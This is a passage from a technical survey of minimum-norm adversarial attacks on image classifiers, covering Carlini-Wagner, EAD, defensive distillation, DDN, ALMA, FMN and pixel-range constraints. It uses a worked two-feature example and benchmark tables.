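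Carlini and Wagner also started from an entirely black image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. None of the resulting images was recognisable as its target digit. Earlier work with JSMA had produced recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5, so their better optimiser gave images that looked less like the target class.

### Mixing L1 and L2

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, kept the logit margin and added an L1 penalty to the distance:

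minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

EAD stands for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, after the statisticians' name for a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties. Setting β = 0 gives Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. In the two-feature example, with c large enough, the solution is

δ = (0.12 − 0.08β, 0.16 + 0.06β) for β up to 1.5.

It moves from the L2 answer at β = 0 to the L1 answer, (0, 0.25), at β = 1.5 and stays there for larger β.

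The L1 penalty has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient methods handle badly, so after each gradient step Chen and colleagues shrink every pixel's change by β and set any change smaller than β to zero. When they used Carlini and Wagner's change of variables instead, raising β from 0 to 0.01 barely affected the mean L1 distortion on MNIST (22.46 to 22.27). With their own solver, the same increase in β reduced the mean L1 distortion from 22.63 to 13.56 and raised the mean L2 distortion from 1.95 to 2.40.

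EAD's examples also transferred better than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues made adversarial digits using an undefended network and tested them on one protected by defensive distillation. EAD reached nearly 99% success at κ = 50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack peaked at nearly 88% at κ = 40. Very large values of κ lowered the success rate, perhaps because the optimiser could no longer reach the required lead.

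### The test on defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) had introduced it. The method divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender proceeds as follows:

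1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The original tests of defensive distillation used JSMA, limited to changing 112 features, on 900 image-target pairs per model. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which seemed to show that the network had become less sensitive to small changes. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

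The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gave a less encouraging explanation. A network trained at temperature 100, with its logits divided by 100, learns to produce logits about 100 times as large. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, nearly every probability is so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

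Multiplying the logits of the two-feature classifier by 100 would have the same effect. The slope of the acceptance probability would fall almost to zero at the applicant's position, but the boundary would not move.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before the softmax and changed how JSMA picks pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels on average.

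The logit margin avoids the softmax, so it needs no such correction. In Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, all three of their attacks succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. The mean L2 change for random targets was 2.2 on MNIST, up from 1.76 without distillation, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.33. They conclude that distillation added almost no value, which slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the change nearly doubled but was still too small to see. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST made no difference to the distance (the correlation was −0.05). The defence also failed against examples transferred from an undefended network, though these needed κ = 40 to reach 100% success.

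Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the defence. They attributed its weaknesses to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the model's errors, and to the transfer of attacks from undefended models. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an outlier class for inputs on which the first network is uncertain. In what they call preliminary tests on MNIST, it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and detected many altered digits. An optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner could still evade it with κ between 2 and 2.5.

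### Later losses

The logit margin still depends on the scale of the logits. If a defender multiplies them all by 100, the classifier's decisions stay the same, but the loss and its gradient become 100 times larger. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

The comparison covered 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks and used an untargeted attack that maximises the loss within a fixed distance. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. DLR was only slightly stronger than the logit margin on average, but on individual models the logit margin was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better. For models trained to resist L2 attacks, the choice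 of loss made little difference.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the model per image. It scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any of them found, with a maximum score of 100. EAD still ranked fifth for L1, scoring 70 on CIFAR-10 and 90.7 on the much larger ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5. The limit on passes probably lowered its score, because it repeats a whole optimisation for each threshold.

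The choice of loss may also explain one of the largest gaps in the benchmark. For L2 on ImageNet, Croce and Hein's attack scored 36.2 in its original code, which used cross-entropy, and 95.9 in a library that uses DLR by default. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale or project the gradient before each step, so a loss with a very small slope doesn't force them to take very small steps.

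## What the trade-off constant does

The constant c sets how heavily the misclassification loss counts against the distance. Carlini and Wagner state without proof that for some c > 0 the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. For a loss like their logit margin, which is zero whenever the attack succeeds, a few lines are enough to prove the stronger claim that the two problems have the same solution for every c above a certain threshold.

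### Why every c above a threshold gives the nearest success

Write D(δ) for the distance and f(x + δ) for the loss. Suppose f is zero whenever the target wins or ties, and positive otherwise. Let δ* be a global minimiser of D + c·f inside the box, and suppose that it succeeds. Now take any other successful perturbation δ. Both losses are zero, so

D(δ*) = D(δ*) + c·f(x + δ*) ≤ D(δ) + c·f(x + δ) = D(δ).

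No success is nearer than δ*. The value of c dropped out because it multiplies zero on both sides.

Raising c further leaves the objective at δ* equal to D(δ*) and increases it at every failing point, so δ* remains a minimiser and no failing point can tie with it.

To find the threshold, compare the nearest success δ* with a failing perturbation δ that is shorter. The success has the lower total when

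c ≥ (D(δ*) − D(δ)) / f(x + δ).

The right-hand side is the distance saved by stopping before the perturbation succeeds, divided by the remaining loss. The threshold is the supremum of this ratio over all failing perturbations.

That value can be infinite. A loss equal to the square of the margin flattens out near the boundary, so stopping just short of the boundary reduces the distance and adds almost no loss. In the two-feature example with squared distance, the minimiser under this loss has a score of −1/(1 + 25c), which is negative for every c. The applicant gets closer to acceptance as c grows but never reaches it. Wachter and colleagues also square their loss, which is one reason their method keeps raising the weight.

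### The threshold in the two-feature example

The applicant at (0.2, 0.3) has a score of −1, and the gradient of the score is (3, 4), with length 5. With the margin loss and squared L2 distance, the objective is

δ₁² + δ₂² + c·max(1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 0).

The best direction is along the gradient, so δ = t(3, 4). Before the boundary, the objective is 25t² + c(1 − 25t), which is lowest at t = c/2. At c = 0.04, this gives t = 0.02 and a change of (0.06, 0.08), half of what the applicant needs. At c = 0.08, it gives t = 0.04 and a change of (0.12, 0.16), which reaches the nearest accepted point. Beyond the boundary, the loss is constant while the distance keeps growing, so increasing c further doesn't change the solution.

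For any linear score and squared L2 distance, the threshold is

2 × (margin to be crossed) / (length of the gradient)².

Here that is 2 × 1/25 = 0.08. For an applicant at (0.1, 0.1), whose score is −2.1, the threshold is 0.168, although the bank uses the same classifier for both. Halving all the logits leaves every decision unchanged, but it halves the margin and divides the squared gradient by four, so the first applicant's threshold doubles to 0.16.

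With the unsquared distance, a step of length s along the gradient adds s to the distance and removes 5s from the margin, so the objective is s + c(1 − 5s) until the step reaches the boundary. If c is below 0.2, every step adds more to the distance than it removes from the penalty, so the minimiser is no change. If c is above 0.2, the minimiser is the nearest accepted point. Neither case gives a solution partway to the boundary. In a linear classifier, the threshold is the same for every applicant because it depends only on the gradient.

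### Losses that keep falling after success

The proof fails for cross-entropy because its value varies among successful perturbations, so c no longer cancels. The table gives the length of the best perturbation in the two-feature example for several values of c. The shortest successful perturbation has length 0.2.

| c | Margin loss, squared distance | Margin loss, unsquared distance | Cross-entropy, squared distance |
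|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.100 (refused) | 0 (refused) | 0.066 (refused) |
| 0.08 | 0.200 | 0 (refused) | 0.120 (refused) |
| 0.16 | 0.200 | 0 (refused) | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.866 |

With cross-entropy, c sets how far the solution overshoots, and only one value gives the right length.

A weighted sum can also miss the nearest success. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack as minimising both the loss and the size of the perturbation. Plotting the lowest loss attainable at each distance gives a trade-off curve. For a fixed c, minimising the weighted sum means sliding a straight line towards the curve and taking the first point it touches. If part of the curve bends inwards, away from the approaching line, the line touches the curve on either side of that part but never within it, so no value of c finds a nearest success that lies there.

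Suppose there are only three candidates:

- no change, with distance 0 and cross-entropy 1.3, which fails;
- a small change, with distance 1 and cross-entropy 0.6, which succeeds;
- a larger change, with distance 1.2 and cross-entropy 0.1, which succeeds comfortably.

The small change has a lower objective than no change only if c is above 1.43, and a lower objective than the larger change only if c is below 0.4. No c satisfies both, so a search over c would never return the small change, although it is the nearest success. The solution switches from no change to the larger change as c rises past 1. With the margin loss, both successful changes have zero loss, so the small change has the lowest objective for every c above about 1.

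If the loss and the distance are both convex, the curve cannot bend this way. For a deep network nothing rules it out.

### Why c still matters to a gradient search

The proof applies to global minimisers, but gradient descent on a neural network finds local ones. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone using the margin loss can set c to a very large value, such as a million, without tuning it.

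Carlini and Wagner ran their logit-margin attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the adversarial examples were then further from the original images. A perfect optimiser would not have produced this increase in distance. They attribute it to the search being greedy, since the distance term has almost no effect on the first steps when c is large. Those steps may lead to a part of the decision boundary that isn't the nearest, and the search has settled there by the time the distance term has any influence.

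Large constants also make the steps hard to control. The two-feature example shows this under plain gradient descent with squared distance and a step size of 0.01. At c = 0.1, the margin loss pushes the input by 0.005 at each step. The input crosses the boundary after 80 steps and then stays within about 0.005 of it. At c = 10, the first step is 0.5 long, two and a half times the distance needed. The distance term then shrinks the perturbation by 2% a step until, 46 steps later, the input falls back below the boundary and the loss pushes it across again. This does little harm here because the boundary is flat and the input passes close to the best point on its way back. In a network, a jump of that size can land near a different part of the boundary or in the region of another class. The Adam optimiser rescales its steps, which limits the jumps, but the loss still dominates their direction.

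Too small a constant causes the opposite problem. Carlini and Wagner note that a search leaves its starting point only if 1/c is smaller than the slope of the loss there. This condition applies to the unsquared distance and gives the same threshold of 0.2 in the two-feature example. With the squared distance, the search always starts to move, but a small constant gives the loss little weight, so the search stalls as soon as the distance term rises as fast as the weighted loss falls.

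### The binary search and its cost

Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, because gradient descent then reduces both terms together instead of one after the other. For 70% of MNIST instances, this choice gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest that the same attack found with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%. The true minimum could be shorter than any perturbation the attack found.

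Like Tabacof and Valle's search, the search for c narrows the interval between a value that fails and a larger one that succeeds. Each value tried requires a full run of gradient descent.

Binary search assumes that if one c succeeds, every larger c will too. The proof guarantees this for global minimisers, but a local search can succeed at one value and fail at a larger one. It is therefore safer to keep the closest successful result from all the rounds than to rely on the last round.

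Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 steps for each image and target. Much of that was probably unnecessary, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. But even 20 rounds of 1,000 steps is far too much computation to repeat for every image during training.

The best c also varies between images, so it can't be found once and reused. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports the best c that the attack found for each of a set of MNIST images. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models trained on adversarial examples often needed larger values than ordinary models did. The threshold formula predicts this, because such training tends to push the boundary further away and reduce the slope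 of the loss.

### DDN: a length that adapts instead of a weight

The same paper introduced an attack with no c in it, called decoupled direction and norm (DDN). The gradient chooses only the direction of the perturbation. A separate rule sets its L2 length, ε, according to whether the last attempt worked. Starting with ε = 1 and no perturbation, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, rescale it to unit length, and add a step in the helpful direction to the perturbation.
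2. If the current image already fools the classifier, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Stretch or shrink the new perturbation so that its length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixels to their range and round them to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image.

The attack returns the adversarial example it found that is closest to the original image. The steps in item 1 get shorter over the run, from 1 down to 0.01. The 5% figure comes from the image format. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one brightness level in one pixel, and 100 successive cuts of 5% reduce a length of 1 to roughly that size.

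In the two-feature example (leaving out the rounding), the first iteration raises ε to 1.05 and produces a perturbation along (3, 4) that goes well past the boundary. Then ε falls by 5% at a time until a perturbation of length 0.203 succeeds and the next, of length 0.193, fails. After that, ε alternately grows and shrinks, and each pair of steps lowers it by 0.25%, because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. Within another dozen iterations, the smallest successful perturbation has a length of 0.2004.

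Both weaknesses of cross-entropy described above disappear. Extra confidence has no effect on ε, which depends only on the label, and rescaling the gradient makes its original size irrelevant. On a curved boundary, the perturbation keeps changing direction until the sphere of radius ε just touches the boundary. The gradient is then parallel to the perturbation, and only the perturbation's length still changes.

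Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's L2 penalty attack, using up to nine rounds of 10,000 steps for the latter. The attacks were untargeted and run on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | Average gradient computations | Mean L2 length | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Penalty | 54,007 | 1.396 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 seconds |
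| CIFAR-10 | Penalty | 36,009 | 0.154 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | Penalty | 21,309 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |

DDN was 4% worse on MNIST and better on the other two datasets, using less than 0.5% of the gradient computations. It failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images with 100 steps and on none with 300.

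The penalty attack performed poorly with few steps. With one fixed c and 100 steps, its perturbations on ImageNet had a mean length of 0.986, even though c and the step size had been tuned for each dataset. With the hardest target on MNIST, it succeeded on only 31.7% of images, while DDN succeeded on all of them in the same number of steps. DeepFool's perturbations on ImageNet had a lower median length than DDN's (0.266 against 0.319 for DDN's run with the most steps), but DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images.

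### ALMA: estimating the weight during the search

DDN works only for L2. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) wanted a method as fast as DDN that would accept any differentiable distance, as the penalty attack does. Their attack, ALMA, keeps a weight on the misclassification term but adjusts that weight at every step.

At the nearest success, the gradient of the distance equals the gradient of the constraint multiplied by some weight μ, called the Lagrange multiplier. In the two-feature example with squared distance, this means 2δ = μ(3, 4). Substituting δ = (0.12, 0.16) gives μ = 0.08, which is also the threshold for c. An augmented Lagrangian method estimates μ as it runs.

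Let y measure how far the original class is ahead, so that y is negative once the attack has succeeded. ALMA uses the difference of logits ratio for y, slightly modified so that it never exceeds 1. It adds to the distance a penalty with two settings, μ and ρ:

- μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 while the attack is failing (y ≥ 0);
- μy / (1 − ρy) once it has succeeded (y < 0).

The slope of this penalty is μ at y = 0. It is steeper when the attack is failing (y > 0) and gentler when it has succeeded (y < 0), and a larger ρ increases the difference. The method then uses the slope at the current point as its next estimate of μ, so the estimate does not change on the boundary, where y = 0. With μ = ρ = 1, a failure at y = 1 gives a new estimate of 3.5, and a success at y = −0.5 gives 0.44.

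Textbook versions solve the whole minimisation before each correction of μ, which Rony and colleagues found too slow to compete. ALMA interleaves the two:

1. Compute y and the new estimate of μ, and average it with the old one.
2. Take a gradient step on the distance plus the penalty, and clip the pixels to their range.
3. Every ten steps, if nothing has succeeded yet and y has not fallen by at least 5%, multiply ρ by 1.2.
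4. Once something has succeeded, start shrinking the step size.

Without the averaging in item 1, μ jumped about, and each jump pushed the image further away than necessary. For one MNIST digit, the final L2 length was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it.

On CIFAR-10, across three models, Rony and colleagues report a median L2 length of 0.38 for ALMA after 1,000 steps and 0.40 after 100. The penalty attack also reached 0.40 but used about 8,000 forward passes. On ImageNet, the medians were 0.35 for ALMA and 0.57 for the penalty attack.

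The penalty attack did worst on MNIST, where the geometric mean of its success rates on four models was 40%. One very low value greatly lowers a geometric mean, and here the attack succeeded on only 3% of images for a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that gives provable robustness. Running the attack for ten times as many steps made no difference. ALMA succeeded on every image for all four models.

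The penalty attack's generality has some value. With LPIPS, a distance that compares how another network responds to the two images, it found closer examples on CIFAR-10 than ALMA did (0.0047 against 0.0060), but it used more than six times the computation. On ImageNet, ALMA found the closer examples (0.0113 against 0.0207). ALMA's own generality is a disadvantage with L1, where attacks built for that norm found smaller changes on both datasets, although they failed on some images.

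### FMN: one procedure for four norms

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) took the other approach and extended DDN's idea from L2 to L0, L1 and L∞. Its fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) also adapts a length ε, but treats it as an upper limit. Each iteration has two parts.

First it updates ε:

- If nothing has succeeded yet, set ε to the current size of the perturbation plus the logit margin still to be crossed, divided by the dual norm of the gradient. This is the distance formula for a flat boundary.
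- If the current image fails but an earlier one succeeded, increase ε slightly.
- If the current image succeeds, reduce ε slightly, and never let it exceed the size of the best success so far.

FMN then takes a step along the rescaled gradient. If the perturbation is now larger than ε in the chosen norm, FMN replaces it with the nearest perturbation within that limit. Both the steps and the adjustments to ε shrink during the run.

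For L2 in the two-feature example, FMN's first estimate, ε = 1/5, is exact. The gradient step overshoots, the projection shortens the perturbation to that length, and FMN reaches the boundary after one iteration.

DDN does not carry over to other norms, as the example shows for L1. The gradient always points along (3, 4), so a method that only rescales the perturbation stays on that line, where the smallest successful change is (0.12, 0.16), with an L1 size of 0.28. FMN starts with ε = 1/4 and takes a step of length 1 to (0.6, 0.8). The L1 projection then subtracts the same amount from both features to bring the L1 size down to 0.25, which gives (0.025, 0.225). This narrowly fails, so ε rises to 0.256. After the next step and projection, the first feature is back at zero and the change is (0, 0.256), which succeeds. FMN then only has to shrink this change towards the minimum, (0, 0.25).

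Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks after 1,000 queries to the model, first with the same settings for every image in a dataset and then with the best settings for each image. For the penalty attack, the settings were the step size and the starting value of c. The table gives median L2 lengths for untargeted attacks, with results for dataset-wide settings before the slash and results for image-by-image settings after it.

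| Model | Penalty | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.63 / 1.49 | 1.47 / 1.46 | 1.61 / 1.41 |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ attacks | 5.15 / 4.22 | 2.01 / 1.71 | 1.42 / 1.23 |
| MNIST, trained on L2 attacks | 3.71 / 2.78 | 2.62 / 2.56 | 2.61 / 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attacks and extra data | 1.00 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
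| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the settings separately for each image removes most of the penalty attack's disadvantage. Its objective was adequate there, but it lacked a good c for each image. The query budget was also tight, since 1,000 queries cover only about four full rounds of the attack's nine-round search over c.

Even with better settings, the attack still did badly on the MNIST model trained on L∞ attacks. On a fourth MNIST model, another provably robust network, it failed on more than half the images, so it has no median perturbation size. Pintor and colleagues suspect that robust models like these have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images. In a very flat region, the attack would need a very large c at the start, whereas DDN and FMN rescale the gradient and take a full step anyway. FMN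 still had some trouble on the fourth model, with a median of 1.56 against 1.15 for DDN.

FMN and the penalty attack take about the same time per query, so their total running times differ because they need different numbers of queries. On the ordinary MNIST model, FMN needed 16 queries to get within 10% of its final result, while the penalty attack needed 110.

### Tuning what is left

Without c, an attacker still has to choose a loss, an optimiser, a step size and a schedule for reducing it. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) rebuilt FMN so that each of these can be swapped, and they automated the choice. They ran 32 trials for each of 12 combinations on the model under attack. The first eight trials were spread over the range of possible settings. For each remaining trial, they chose the settings with a statistical model fitted to the results so far, aiming for the lowest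 median perturbation.

They tested this on 12 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, measuring accuracy under attack within a fixed distance, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The tuned FMN beat the original on all nine CIFAR-10 models, for example by reducing accuracy from 63.5% to 59.6% on one. They also report that it beat APGD, Croce and Hein's attack that maximises the loss within a fixed distance, on seven of the nine.

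That second result slightly overstates the method's performance, because it uses the best of three tuned versions for each model, chosen after seeing the test results. The version that tuning had ranked first beat the better of two APGD variants on four models, tied on one and lost on four, often by only a few images in 1,000. On the three ImageNet models, where the paper reports only the top-ranked version, it won each time by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

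Mura and colleagues did not include the penalty attack, but their results are relevant to whether dropping c removes the need for tuning. The best step size varied between models from 0.031 to 10, the lower and upper limits they allowed. Tuning one combination took 263 seconds, so all 12 would take about 53 minutes per model. After that, attacking a batch of 128 images took about 5 seconds, compared with 18 to 20 for APGD with a binary search over the distance. An attacker tunes once per model but has to search for c again for every image.

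### The attacks under one budget

These papers each compared a new attack with older ones under conditions their authors chose. Cinà and colleagues ran every attack with its default settings and the same limit on passes, except that they shortened the penalty attack's search over c to fit that limit. Their group wasn't neutral either, since it includes inventors of DDN, ALMA and FMN, but it tested many versions of the rival attacks.

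The table shows L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models. An attack would score 100 if, for every image, it matched the closest example that any attack found. The DDN scores are for the version in the Foolbox library, and the others are for versions in the AdvLib library.

| Model | Penalty | ALMA | FMN | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Certified defence | 58.2 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 88.7 |
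| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 81.3 | 62.5 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0 | 37.6 | 81.2 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 94.4 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| Average | 81.8 | 76.0 | 90.8 | 92.9 |

The old penalty attack is only two or three points behind against an undefended model, even with its search cut short, but it falls further behind on three of the four defended models. ALMA is the least consistent of the four attacks. It has the highest score in the table on two models, but its average is below the penalty attack's. Adapting the weight during the search is probably not the cause, because PDGD, a primal-dual attack that also does this, averaged 91.7.

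The choice of software can matter more than the choice of method. On the model with adversarial training for unseen attacks, five implementations of the penalty attack scored between 44.8 and 95.2. DDN scored 82.4 on that model in one AdvLib version and 98.0 in another, less than three points above the best penalty implementation. The higher-scoring version is labelled "NQ", which presumably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that it skips the rounding to 256 levels.

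The ranking changes for the other norms. For L∞, APGD or its targeted variant came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although neither minimises the perturbation directly and both needed a search over the distance. For L1, PDPGD, a relative of PDGD, came first on CIFAR-10, and APGD came first on ImageNet. For L0, the sigma-zero attack scored 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet, while FMN came second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3. No attack scored 100 for any norm, so running several and keeping the closest result finds smaller perturbations than any one alone.

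## Keeping pixels and features within their range

A perturbation can be small and fool the classifier but still produce an input that cannot exist, such as an image with a pixel brighter than white. The box constraint rules these inputs out. If the search ignores this constraint and values are clipped into range only at the end, the clipped input may no longer fool the classifier.

### Why clipping at the end can fail

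Keep the weights of the two-feature classifier, but make the bank stricter and start from an applicant whose second feature is already near its upper limit:

score(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.2, with x = (0.2, 0.9) and both features between 0 and 1.

The score is again −1, so the shortest L2 change is again (0.12, 0.16). It leads to (0.32, 1.06), which is outside the range. Clipping gives (0.32, 1), where the score is −0.24 and the bank still refuses. Clipping lowered x₂ by 0.06, which lowered the score by 4 × 0.06 = 0.24.

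The nearest valid answer is (0.4, 1). The second feature rises by 0.1, which adds 0.4 to the score, so the first must rise by 0.2 to add the remaining 0.6. The distance is 0.224, compared with 0.2 for the invalid answer. In general, when a pixel reaches its limit, the others must change more to make up the difference.

The range also affects how much the choice of distance matters. Without it, L1, L2 and L∞ gave three different points, but with it all three give (0.4, 1). The L1 solution can no longer change x₂ alone, because raising x₂ to 1 leaves the score at −0.6. Only L0 gives a different solution, which is to raise x₁ alone by at least 1/3.

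### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this rule into an algorithm. For L2, the solution moves each feature by λ times its weight, with the same λ for all of them, and cuts the movement off at the feature's limit. To find λ:

1. Work out the λ at which each feature reaches its limit. In the example, this is 0.1/4 = 0.025 for x₂ and 0.8/3 ≈ 0.267 for x₁.
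2. Sort these values and go through them in order, computing the total gain in score at each. At λ = 0.025 the gain is 0.625, which is too little. At 0.267 it is 2.8, which is more than enough.
3. Between those two values only x₁ is still moving, so solve 9λ + 0.4 = 1. This gives λ = 1/15 and the change (0.2, 0.1).

Sorting is the slowest part, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of pixels. For L1, the algorithm pushes the features to their limits one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the score is high enough. For L∞, it moves all of them by the same amount, except those that reach their limits first.

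For a neural network, the computed point may not lie on the real boundary, so Hein and Andriushchenko run a binary search over the required gain in score until it does.

They report that the main attacks of the time clipped their results instead. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, include DeepFool among these attacks. DeepFool repeats its step, which can make up for the effect of clipping. In the example, each further L2 step and clip removes 36% of the remaining gap, so the score goes from −0.24 to −0.154 to −0.098 and the input approaches (0.4, 1). With L1 the same scheme gets stuck, because every step raises x₂, which has the larger weight, and every clip puts it back to 1.

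Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, computes the exact projection at every step. This projection doesn't exist if the approximate boundary lies entirely outside the box. For example, if the constant in the score were −7.5, even (1, 1) would score −0.5, and the bank would refuse every valid applicant. With a linear classifier, this means that no solution exists within the box, but with a network the linear approximation may just be poor. FAB therefore moves to the corner of the box closest to the approximate boundary and computes a new gradient there.

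### Building the range into a gradient search

The L-BFGS method that Szegedy and colleagues used has built-in limits on pixel values, but relying on them means the attacker can't use a different optimiser. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, which has no such limits but found solutions as good as those from plain gradient descent, and found them much faster. They tried three ways of adding the limits.

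One way to keep pixels within their range is to take an ordinary gradient step and then clip them, which is called projected gradient descent. Clipping after every step, rather than once at the end, lets later steps make up for what the clip removed. But it interferes with optimisers that use momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one, because the clip changes the pixel without changing the stored momentum. Suppose the optimiser keeps 90% of its last step, and that step pushed x₂ against its upper limit by 0.05. If the gradient now pulls x₂ back by 0.005 per step, momentum still holds x₂ at its limit for six more steps before it moves back.

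Another way is to leave δ unconstrained and clip inside the objective, so that the loss becomes f(clip(x + δ)). This avoids the conflict with momentum, but once a pixel has gone past its limit, small changes to it don't affect the loss, so the loss provides no gradient to move it back inside, even when that would help. The distance term still pulls the pixel towards its original value, which is enough if that value was strictly inside the range. But if the pixel started at exactly 0 and stepped below it, plain gradient descent only moves it back towards 0 from below, where the loss is still flat. This may happen often with handwritten digits, which have large areas of pure black.

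The third way is a change of variables. For each pixel, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number w, and the pixel is

x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so x' stays between 0 and 1 for any w. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as a smoothed version of clipping that avoids the flat spots.

Pixels near black or white respond weakly to changes in w, because the slope of x' with respect to w is 2x'(1 − x'). This is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.18 at a brightness of 0.9 and about 0.02 at 0.99. The search cannot start from a pixel at exactly 0 or 1, because w would be infinite. Carlini and Wagner scale the function by slightly more than ½ to make the starting value finite. The slope there is still tiny, though Adam's rescaled steps partly compensate.

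Without that extra scaling, the search could not reach the right answer in the example either, where x₂ = 1. If it stopped at x₂ = 0.99, it would need x₁ = 0.413, and the distance would be 0.232 instead of 0.224.

The table gives the mean distortions Carlini and Wagner found on handwritten digits with the logit margin, which succeeded every time.

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
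|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables (tanh) | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projection after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the objective clearly works worst. Projection works as well as tanh or slightly better, so its conflict with Adam's momentum, described above, seems to do little harm in practice. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their final L2 attack. The method matters more with a poor loss. With the probability margin and random targets, the attack succeeded on 44% of instances using tanh and 74% using projection, perhaps because tanh shrinks slopes that the softmax has already made very small.

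*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) still presents the attack in its tanh form. The tanh form works badly with an L1 penalty, however, so Chen and colleagues' solver for EAD projects each pixel onto its range instead.

*An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses tanh with such distances as well. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, keeps two copies of the image. It adjusts one to minimise the distance and the other to minimise the misclassification loss, with a penalty on their difference to draw them together. Only the second copy uses tanh, so small changes in the first can still be set to exactly zero.

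### When the size of the change is limited too

Attacks such as FMN and APGD limit the size of the perturbation while they search, so each step has to respect both that limit and the pixel range. For L∞, both limits are boxes, so clipping can enforce them together. For L1, Croce and Hein (2021) proved in *Mind the Box* that the shortcut of projecting onto the size limit and then clipping to the pixel range prevents the attack from reaching part of the allowed region.

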